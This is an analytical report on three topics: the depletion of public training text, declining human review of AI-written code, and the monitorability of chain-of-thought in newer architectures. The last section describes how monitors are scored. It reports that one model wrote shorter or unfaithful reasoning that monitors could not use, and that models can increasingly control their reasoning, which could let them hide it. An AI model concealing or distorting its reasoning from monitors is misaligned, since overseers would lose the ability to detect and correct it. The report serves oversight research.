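Developers of open-weight models often publish the size of their training sets. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2, released in 2023, and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 15.5 trillion. DeepSeek's training sets grew from 14.8 trillion tokens for V3 to more than 32 trillion for V4, according to Kili Technology's *Data Story DeepSeek V4*. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for the larger version, V4 Pro.

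| Model | Release | Disclosed tokens | Tokens if use had grown 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15–15.6 trillion | 15 trillion |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 28 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 47 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 33 trillion | 94 trillion |

Some developers kept up with the trend for longer. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in spring 2025, almost exactly the projected amount. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, a year later, used slightly fewer tokens than Qwen3 and about a third of the amount projected for that time. From Llama 3 to V4 Pro, disclosed use grew by about 45% a year. At that rate, it would reach the effective stock around the end of 2033, just after Epoch's 80% interval ends.

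These totals may also overstate the use of public human-written text. DeepSeek describes its pretraining data as a mixture of public and licensed material but does not give the amount of each. Training sets can also include AI-generated text.

However, the forecast concerns the largest training runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's was probably far from the largest. The model uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, which implies about 10²⁵ operations in training, one five-thousandth of the 5 × 10²⁸ at which Epoch expected the stock to run out. Its developer overtrained it heavily, at over 600 tokens per active parameter, but it has few enough active parameters that the total number of operations stayed modest.

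Companies with much more computing power could be much closer to the limit. A hypothetical closed model trained with 10²⁷ operations would need 58 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, but with tenfold overtraining it would need about 180 trillion, roughly half the effective stock in late 2026. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth without knowing the model's size or its training set. Epoch had the same problem with its starting point. There were no disclosed figures for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, so Epoch inferred about 13 trillion tokens from estimates of the computing power used to train them.

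Even for open-weight models, disclosure is uneven. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, NVIDIA's page for users of that model, describes the training set only as having more than 10 trillion tokens and lists the collection method as undisclosed. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) uses 24 indicators to compare what developers document about pretraining, but its 41 entries are all open-weight or open-source models.

The disclosed figures cast doubt on the earliest projected dates, but it is too soon to judge the median date, 2028. None of the training sets above is close to 100 trillion tokens, so there is no public sign that anyone used up the stock in 2025, as projected in the hundredfold overtraining case, or by summer 2026, as projected in the case with the smallest stock. If a closed developer uses up the stock first, the public may not find out.

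Two prominent claims that AI developers had already reached the limit are harder to defend. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a conference talk that the field had reached "peak data". In January 2025 Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said that AI training had basically exhausted human knowledge during 2024. Neither gave a quantity. Llama 3's training set was only about 5% of Epoch's central estimate of the stock, and DeepSeek later more than doubled the size of its own training set. Sutskever's claim is more plausible if he meant that the supply of new text had stopped growing fast enough to matter, rather than that the text had run out.

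Repetition can make such claims look better supported than they are. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* reports that the AI Index, an annual report on the field, discusses peak data and gives possible exhaustion dates of 2026 to 2032. These dates match Epoch's interval, so they are probably the same forecast rather than independent evidence for it.

### Text that exists but is off limits

Developers can lose access to text long before they use it up. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to specify which pages automated programs may copy, and can add further restrictions to their terms of service. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, examined how these restrictions had changed at the websites that supplied text for three public training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma.

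The audit covered about 14,000 sites. Nearly 4,000 were the largest sources in the three collections, and the other 10,000 were a random sample of the 10 million sites found in all three. For each site the researchers collected monthly copies of the robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's text as restricted by robots.txt if the site completely blocked at least one crawler from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive.

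Restrictions rose quickly after OpenAI and Google introduced separate crawlers for AI in 2023. In about a year, the restricted share grew from around 1% to 5–7% of all tokens, and from under 3% to 20–33% of tokens from the largest sites. For news sites in that group, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. Terms of service restricted the use of 45–55% of all tokens, but most crawlers do not follow those terms.

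The headline shares overstate what any one company lost, because a site needed to block only one crawler to count as restricted. Among the largest sites in C4, owners blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of tokens and Google's AI crawler from 9.8%. Robots.txt is also not legally enforceable, and blocking crawlers today does not remove the copies that developers already have.

Longpre and colleagues also forecast that, by April 2025, sites would use robots.txt to put a further 2–4 percentage points of all tokens off limits, and 7–11 points among the largest sources. Later studies count websites instead of tokens, so they can't show whether this happened.

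They do show that blocking is common among news publishers and rare in much of the rest of the web. According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), reputable news sites kept adding AI crawlers to their block lists until at least May 2025. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that just under 60% of the top 500 news sites blocked AI crawlers, compared with under 10% of top retailers. Among the million most popular sites, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler in August and September 2025, and 8.9% fully blocked Google's. In a sample of 569 startup sites, *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that 82% did not mention any AI crawler in robots.txt.

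According to the crossing formula, full use would come less than five months sooner if developers lost 28% of the stock, the share of tokens from C4's largest sources that robots.txt restricted in 2024. Losing 45%, the share restricted by terms of service, would bring it forward by about eight and a half months. But the formula treats all tokens as equally useful. Pages from online shops can't easily replace recent news, so a loss of access could hurt a model's knowledge of current events well before it affected the total amount of text.

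### AI-written pages and quieter forums

A growing share of the pages that crawlers collect contains text that AI wrote or edited. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analyzed 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web by Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive. They ran AI detectors on the pages and corrected for the detectors' errors, using labeled examples and pages from before 2022. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained such text. The share had risen by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then.

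*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found a much lower share in July 2026: 10% of English-language pages. A likely reason for the difference is that Visokay and colleagues corrected for AI text that the detectors missed and left out pages with under 500 characters of main text. Language can't explain it, because they found more AI text in English than in other languages.

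AI text is more common on new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in more than a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center cautions that only 10–15% of pages carry a date in their code, and that these are not a random subset. Jassem (2026), in *Creeping AI*, reports that the firm Graphite found AI wrote about as many new online articles as people did. According to Visokay and colleagues, Graphite's figure for new articles had been roughly stable since early 2025. The AI share of the whole web could still be rising, because older human-written pages become a smaller part of the total as new pages accumulate.

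These figures show that human text has declined as a share of the total, though the amount may not have fallen. Developers therefore have to sort through pages to find the human text. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek, for example, filtered mass-produced automatic content out of V4's web data. Sorting is easier on well-connected sites. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the least central.

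People do seem to be writing less on some sites. *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that new questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, fell from over 200,000 a month to under 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT came out. It also gives 200,000 as the site's monthly peak in 2014, so part of the fall may have come before ChatGPT. The article also describes a study of 24,304 active contributors over 17 months, in which the most skilled were more likely to leave. The share of unanswered questions rose from 19.9% to 25.7%, and contributions fell by about 35%.

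When people ask fewer questions, the stock of text grows more slowly, but the old answers are still there. Slower growth barely changes when text runs out, as the last row of the table of crossing dates shows. It does make the stock less current, since a model can't learn from a forum how to fix a software fault that nobody has discussed there.

### How far substitutes reduce the need for human text

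Critics with the strongest case against the forecast accept its arithmetic but argue that running out of public text would not matter much. Developers can reuse text, generate more, train on other kinds of data, or make better models from the same amount of text.

Repeated passes over the same text are the weakest part of this reply. Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes them, so treating them as a way past the limit would count them twice.

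Developers could also keep the text fixed and enlarge the model. In the scaling law that Villalobos and colleagues use, the avoidable part of a model's prediction error is

L = AN⁻ᵃ + BD⁻ᵇ,

where A, B, a and b are positive constants. More parameters shrink the first term, but the second stays where it is until D grows, so progress eventually levels off. With 300 trillion tokens, they estimate that larger models could sustain slowing progress for another three to six years.

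Better data efficiency could postpone the limit further. Llama 3 and Kimi K2 were trained on nearly the same amount of text, yet K2, released 15 months later, was much stronger. Moonshot says its optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, helps the model learn more from each token. The comparison can't isolate that effect, because K2 also had a different architecture and more elaborate training after the text stage. SemiAnalysis cites Moonshot's figure of about 2.5 times better scaling efficiency for the later Kimi K3 than for K2, but this concerns computing power and does not show how much less text K3 needed.

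Even a moderate gain in efficiency would matter if it continued. Suppose developers needed a third less text each year for the same result, and so slowed the growth of their training sets from 2.5-fold to about 1.67-fold a year. They would then reach full use of the stock of public text in early 2031 instead of autumn 2027. If they instead used as much text as before to train better models, the date would stay the same but matter less.

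Synthetic data, or training material generated by AI, is the only substitute with no obvious limit on supply. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The problem is the quality of the data. O'Brien quotes Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, who compares training on AI output to photocopying a photocopy, with some information lost each time. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a newer study that found the same gradual loss of performance, along with a method for containing it. Mixing human text with synthetic text also helps.

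The risk is smaller where a program can check the output, such as a proof or code with tests, because developers can discard the failures before training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success, works similarly. *Kimi K2* describes a large pipeline that generates examples of tool use, followed by reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. These methods help explain how models could keep improving quickly while disclosed training sets grew by only 45% a year. They help less with history or writing good prose, where no program can reliably mark the answers.

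Other kinds of data have limits too. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training K2 further on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed images and text, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's images and video are too scarce to change their conclusion much. Private messages and closed social networks may hold two quadrillion tokens, but using them would delay full use of the stock by about a year and a half and would seriously violate people's privacy. Hiring writers would cost too much. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

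AI companies are still willing to pay for human writing. In July 2026 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese report on the used-book trade, described AI companies ordering between 1,000 and 1 million books at a time. Books in one common collection average about 140,000 tokens, so a million books of that length would add only 0.14 trillion tokens, less than half a percent of DeepSeek V4 Pro's training set. The buyers presumably want better text than they can find on the web, since they could get that quantity much more cheaply elsewhere.

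## Usage logs and tests of people: human capacity to oversee AI

At one closely studied software company, the share of code changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68% as AI took over writing the code. It is much less clear that people are getting worse at finding faults. Oversight capacity depends on the time people have for checking, the share of AI actions they look at, and their skill at finding faults. These can move in different directions, so a fall in one is not evidence of a fall in the others.

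Suppose AI produces N changes, a fraction f of them are faulty, people look at a share r of the changes, and they catch a share c of the faults in what they look at. The number of faults that get past them is

N × f × (1 − rc).

When reviewers lack time, skipping changes lowers r and skimming them lowers c. With r = 0.9 and c = 0.5, 55% of faults get through. If N then triples and nothing else changes, including how thorough the reviewers are, the number of missed faults also triples.

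### The time people have

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer proposes, usually for a colleague to check before it becomes part of the program. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

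By April 2026 the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61, so a reviewer who read everything would have had roughly 3.5 times as many lines to read (2 × 61 ÷ 35).

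Developers worked slightly more, on about 15 days a month instead of 14. The review records suggest that they mostly didn't use the time they saved on writing code to review it. The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. But a reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without comment, and automated reviewers may already have pointed out the obvious problems.

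Waiting times are harder to interpret. After adjusting for size, He and colleagues found that AI-authored requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same author's other requests in the same month. The AI-authored requests also drew about 9% more human comments, but no extra rounds of revision. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

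On public projects, however, AI agents' requests usually merge faster than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' requests had a lower median time to merge in every month it covered. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found faster merging for all five agents it examined, even though requests from four of them drew more comments than people's did. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), the median review time for agents' merged requests was 3.92 hours for those concerning security and 0.11 hours (under seven minutes) for the rest.

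Seven minutes may be enough to review a small correction, or it may mean that nobody read the code. A long queue can mean that reviewers are overloaded, but the queue can also be short because they have stopped reading. Waiting time is therefore a poor measure of oversight capacity unless we also know how many changes people looked at.

### The share of AI actions that people look at

The most detailed usage logs come from Anthropic, whose *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) combines two kinds of data. Logs from its coding agent, Claude Code, show whole sessions, but only for that product. Records from Anthropic's public interface for other companies' software cover thousands of customers, but only as separate tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command. Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them. Anthropic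 sells Claude Code and argues in the study against rules that would make people approve every action, so it has a commercial interest in how readers interpret the numbers.

The study measures how long Claude Code works in one turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work, either of which could explain the drop.

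Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model can do the same work in less time. Approval settings are a more direct measure. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can let it run without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions.

The study compares newer users with more experienced ones, so it doesn't measure a trend over time. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before it came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusually willing to trust the tool from the start. If enough beginners join, the overall rate of automatic approval can also fall even while every user uses it more often.

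Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each step in advance and instead watch the work, stepping in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, and it means that users who approve fewer steps are not necessarily overseeing the agent less. They may follow its progress, test the result and read the finished code. Someone who clicks "approve" a hundred times in a row may not read any of the requests.

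But the rise in interruptions is modest evidence that people are watching. Experienced users interrupted 9% of turns, and the logs don't show whether they watched the other 91% and were satisfied or had left the room. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Not every interruption is a response to a fault, either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% applies to experienced users, they supplied context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

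The agent may initiate some of the checking itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This saves human attention if the agent can detect its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

In the public-interface data, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. The figure was 73% across all 998,481 calls in the sample. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Claude sometimes misclassified calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true levels are probably lower. These figures cover only one period, so they don't show a decline.

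From August to December 2025, Anthropic employees' interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled. This was a fairly benign decline, as people may have had fewer reasons to step in.

Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. On average, each prompt led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Users rated as experts by a classifier received about 3,200 words per prompt, compared with 600 for novices, so the people best able to check the output also received the most of it. These measures differ from February's and can't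 show whether automatic approval kept rising. The analysis also leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

The software company is the better source for a trend. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

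This is a relative decline. If these percentages start from the same period as the 3.1-fold growth in volume, the number of requests with written human comments grew by a factor of about 1.7 (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39), while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, since their share rose from 11% to 32%. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and strongly pushed their use, so other companies may see a smaller change.

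Public projects started from a much lower level of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. About 61% had no recorded review, and AI agents alone reviewed another 22.6%. Only 15.9% showed any human participation, and some of that was instructions to the agent. These figures probably understate how much people read, because a project's owner can read a change and merge it without recording a review.

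*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* also found that projects reviewed agents' requests less often than people's, but the gap was narrowing because the unreviewed share of agents' requests was falling steadily. Projects that sometimes skip review seemed to decide when to skip it based on risk. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

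Human review can decline overall despite that improvement. Suppose people review 90% of human-written changes throughout, and their review of agents' changes rises from 40% to 60%. If agents' share of all changes grows from 10% to 70%, the share of all changes that people review falls from 85% to 69%. Forecasters of review coverage have to specify whether they mean AI-written changes or all changes, because the two rates can move in opposite directions.

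### Skill at finding faults

The best-known evidence of declining skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the colon. Doctors used the system only on certain dates, so the same 19 doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

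The doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a drop of a fifth within months is striking. But the study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, and something else may have changed between them. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, though adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed at about 0.06. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

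A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rate after they stopped using AI was no better than their rate before they started.

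Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the conflict. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some days while still using AI on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any deskilling might be a temporary habit that fades once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure doctors who give it up more than the many people who will keep using it.

The trials may also conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is an odds ratio of 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, close to the fall among the Polish doctors. The Norwegian trial makes a large loss less likely but doesn't rule out a loss of several percentage points.

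*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied learning a new skill rather than keeping an old one. It randomly assigned 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years of coding experience, to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, which the assistant could solve outright if asked, and then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which most resemble reviewing AI's code. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so this result goes against its commercial interest.

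How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Participants who handed over the whole task averaged 39% on the quiz, while those who had it write code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. Participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have picked the better one. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result from a logic-puzzle experiment. People's independent effort predicted how much they improved, but how often they asked for AI help did not, after accounting for initial ability and independent effort.

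Some of the effect may be lost motivation rather than lost skill. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading-comprehension questions, about half of them with AI help at first. Once the help ended, that group solved 76% of the remaining problems, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped more. People can't lose the ability to read in a single session, so the gap may reflect lost patience. Lost patience may harm oversight about as much as lost skill, since an impatient reviewer also misses faults.

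None of these experiments measured c, the share of an AI system's faults that people catch while reviewing its work. The endoscopists looked for growths, and the programmers answered questions about a library. Data on long-term effects are also scarce. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the large usage logs contain millions of observations but no learning outcomes, while the experiments measure learning in about a thousand people at most. There is reasonably good evidence that relying on AI can keep people from learning a new skill, but the evidence is mixed on whether experienced people lose the skills they already have.

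### Whether AI reviewers can fill the gap

People may not have to do all the checking. AI could read every change, and human reviewers could concentrate on what it flags.

Data from the software company offer some evidence that automated review isn't letting through many more serious faults. As AI review spread, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. But a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, and He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects that surface later and code that becomes hard to maintain. The data are therefore evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not against a gradual one.

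How good would the AI reviewers have to be? Suppose people catch half the faults in the changes they review, AI reviewers catch a share b in theirs, and the two miss faults independently. With the company's coverage figures, the fraction of faults that nobody catches goes from

(1 − 0.89 × 0.5)(1 − 0.19b) to (1 − 0.68 × 0.5)(1 − 0.84b).

These are equal when b is about 0.23, so an AI reviewer that finds about a quarter of faults would make up for the lost human coverage. But there were 3.1 times as many changes. If the rate of faults per change stayed the same, b would have to be about 0.92 to keep the number of missed faults from growing. Both values would be higher if AI reviewers tend to miss the same faults as people, or if the remaining human reviews are less careful than before.

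Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy by 8.1 percentage points. Pedersen and colleagues found a benefit only for less experienced doctors. Even if the Polish decline is real, AI could still help overall. Suppose the detection rate starts at 28.4%, rises by 8.1 points when the system is on, and falls by six points when it is off. A clinic would then find more adenomas than before as long as it used AI in more than 6 ÷ 14.1, or about 43%, of examinations. The doctors' loss of skill would mainly be a problem when the system was unavailable or wrong.

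Other tools save programmers effort in responding to reviewers' comments, but a reviewer still has to notice the fault and write the comment. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a report that developers at Google used machine-generated edits to resolve 7.5% of reviewers' comments, and research on another system that could carry out up to 31%.

### Bainbridge's forecast

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge predicted many of these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which considered factories and aircraft where a computer does the routine work and a person watches it. She argued that the person's skills would deteriorate without practice, and that people would need those skills most when something unusual went wrong. Watching would also fail, because even motivated people can't pay close attention to a screen for more than about half an hour when little is happening. Automatic alarms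 could help, but someone would have to notice if the alarms stopped working.

Bainbridge also saw a problem that better attention wouldn't solve. Companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than people do, then ask a person to check those decisions. The person can judge only whether the results look acceptable, unless the computer works slowly enough and uses familiar enough methods for a human to follow. A user with 2,400 words of output to read after every prompt is in much the same position. Some reviewers can also read a model's chain of thought, if the design still produces one.

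Later accidents seemed to prove her right. Barry Strauch, formerly of the US National Transportation Safety Board, collected several in a 2017 article also titled *Ironies of Automation*. On a cruise ship, an officer who did not understand what the automatic navigation system was doing took over the steering and swung the ship back and forth in larger and larger turns, injuring 298 people. Bainbridge had written that an operator who takes over might make the process oscillate. In another case, pipeline controllers misread alarms for 17 hours while more than 800,000 gallons of oil spilled, and the supervisors they called in made the same mistake.

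Strauch chose these accidents because they fit his argument, so they can't show how often automation makes people worse at their work. The cruise ship accident is also a doubtful example of fading skill. Investigators blamed the senior officers' navigation system settings and poor training in how to use the system, and the officer who took over had not been told about those settings.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined how prolonged use of cockpit automation affects airline pilots' manual flying. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots tested remained good at scanning their instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practiced. It also reports that their cognitive skills weakened, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Bainbridge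 was too pessimistic about physical skills, at least for these pilots, but right about the mental ones, which matter more for checking AI's work.

She also worried that the operators of her day relied on skills they had learned by doing the job manually, and that later generations would lack those skills. Shen and Tamkin's experiment shows how this could happen in programming, but it covered a single session and can't establish that it has happened. Her expectation that people would always have a substantial part in automated systems has held up less well. People still make most of the planning decisions in Claude Code, but at the company He and colleagues studied, almost a third of changes received no human review.

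Bainbridge gave a well-argued mechanism for her warning but no dates or numbers, so it isn't a forecast of decline. In its February study, Anthropic expects the rate at which users interrupt Claude to level off "eventually", which is equally impossible to score. The software company's goal had a number and a deadline, but it was a target for output and didn't cover review.

A scorable forecast would not be hard to write. For example, one could predict that people will write review comments on fewer than 15% of the company's pull requests in April 2027, where a no-change forecast would be 21%. To forecast reviewers' skill, the company would first have to measure it, perhaps by planting known faults in a small sample of changes and counting how many the reviewers find. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting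 the system, but a few planted faults would probably do little harm if the company revealed them soon afterward.

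## Experiments on models: whether newer architectures can still be understood

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of Astra has a newer design that does more calculation between written words, and this is an obvious possible cause. Experiments on smaller models provide only limited evidence for it. They point more clearly to training methods and to models' growing ability to solve problems without writing out the steps.

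### Reading the text and reading the internals

Someone who wants to know why a model acted as it did can read its chain of thought, or have a second model, called a monitor, read it. They can also analyze the model's internal activity, the numbers that its layers compute as it works. A common tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect from these numbers whether, for example, the model is relying on a hint. Another is the logit lens, which converts numbers from the middle of the network into words as if they had come from the last layer. This gives a rough idea of what the model would have written if it had stopped there.

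The chain of thought is informative because of a limit in the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer passes each token through its layers once, so a calculation too long for one pass has to continue in text that the model writes and then reads back. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, OpenAI researcher Korbak (2025) describes this as luck. Transformers have to write out difficult reasoning, and they struggle to leave information out of it even when instructed to.

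Newer designs relax the limit on how much a model can calculate without writing it down. A latent-reasoning model uses the numbers from its last layer as the next input, without first turning them into a word. A looped model still writes words, but it sends each token through some of its layers several times. If it uses F layers once and loops T times through another M layers, its effective depth is F + TM. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped model from ByteDance, goes through all 48 of its layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Its chain of thought is still readable, but the model does more unwritten calculation for each word.

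Developers have a strong commercial reason to use looping. The Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50–90% less computing power. Unwritten reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy. OpenAI says it limited the looping in Astra to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

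### How much monitorability fell

OpenAI had a way to measure monitorability before Astra came out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents the tests from its paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. One model performs a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what it did. In some tests, researchers add a hint and ask the monitor whether the hint changed the answer. In others, the monitor identifies steps the model took, such as using a theorem that the proof requires, or predicts a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

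A monitor's score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. In the 2025 experiments, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer chains were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI was then using had not noticeably reduced monitorability.

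OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies these tests to Astra and Sol. Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths. This was mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains, some nearly empty, that left out the evidence the monitor needed. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. It remained on tests of destructive actions and on one set of health questions. In those health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reason given in the chain appeared unrelated to that opinion.

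Comparing chains of equal length helps find the cause, but it understates the practical change. A user who leaves both models on medium effort gets a much shorter chain from Astra, and Astra scored lower on almost every test at that setting.

Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI attributes some of this improvement to Astra's final answers acknowledging hints more often, and some to errors by the monitor. Monitors that saw everything, as OpenAI's do when Astra is in use, generally did worse with Astra. The monitor in these tests was Sol, which may follow its own style of reasoning more easily than Astra's, so the drop could be somewhat smaller with a different monitor.

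Two models are too few to show a trend, but a related measure, controllability, covers three. It is how well a model can follow instructions about its chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase. High controllability is a bad sign for monitoring because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide it. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

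It is hard to say whether monitorability has declined in models other than OpenAI's, because early measurements are lacking. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher controllability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

### What latent reasoning and looping do

The most direct comparison of written and latent reasoning found that a model does not necessarily become harder to monitor when its reasoning moves out of the text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) compared versions of a Llama model with one billion parameters. One answered immediately, one wrote out its steps, and two reasoned in latent form. For one of the latent versions, a decoder learned during training to turn each hidden step back into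 text.

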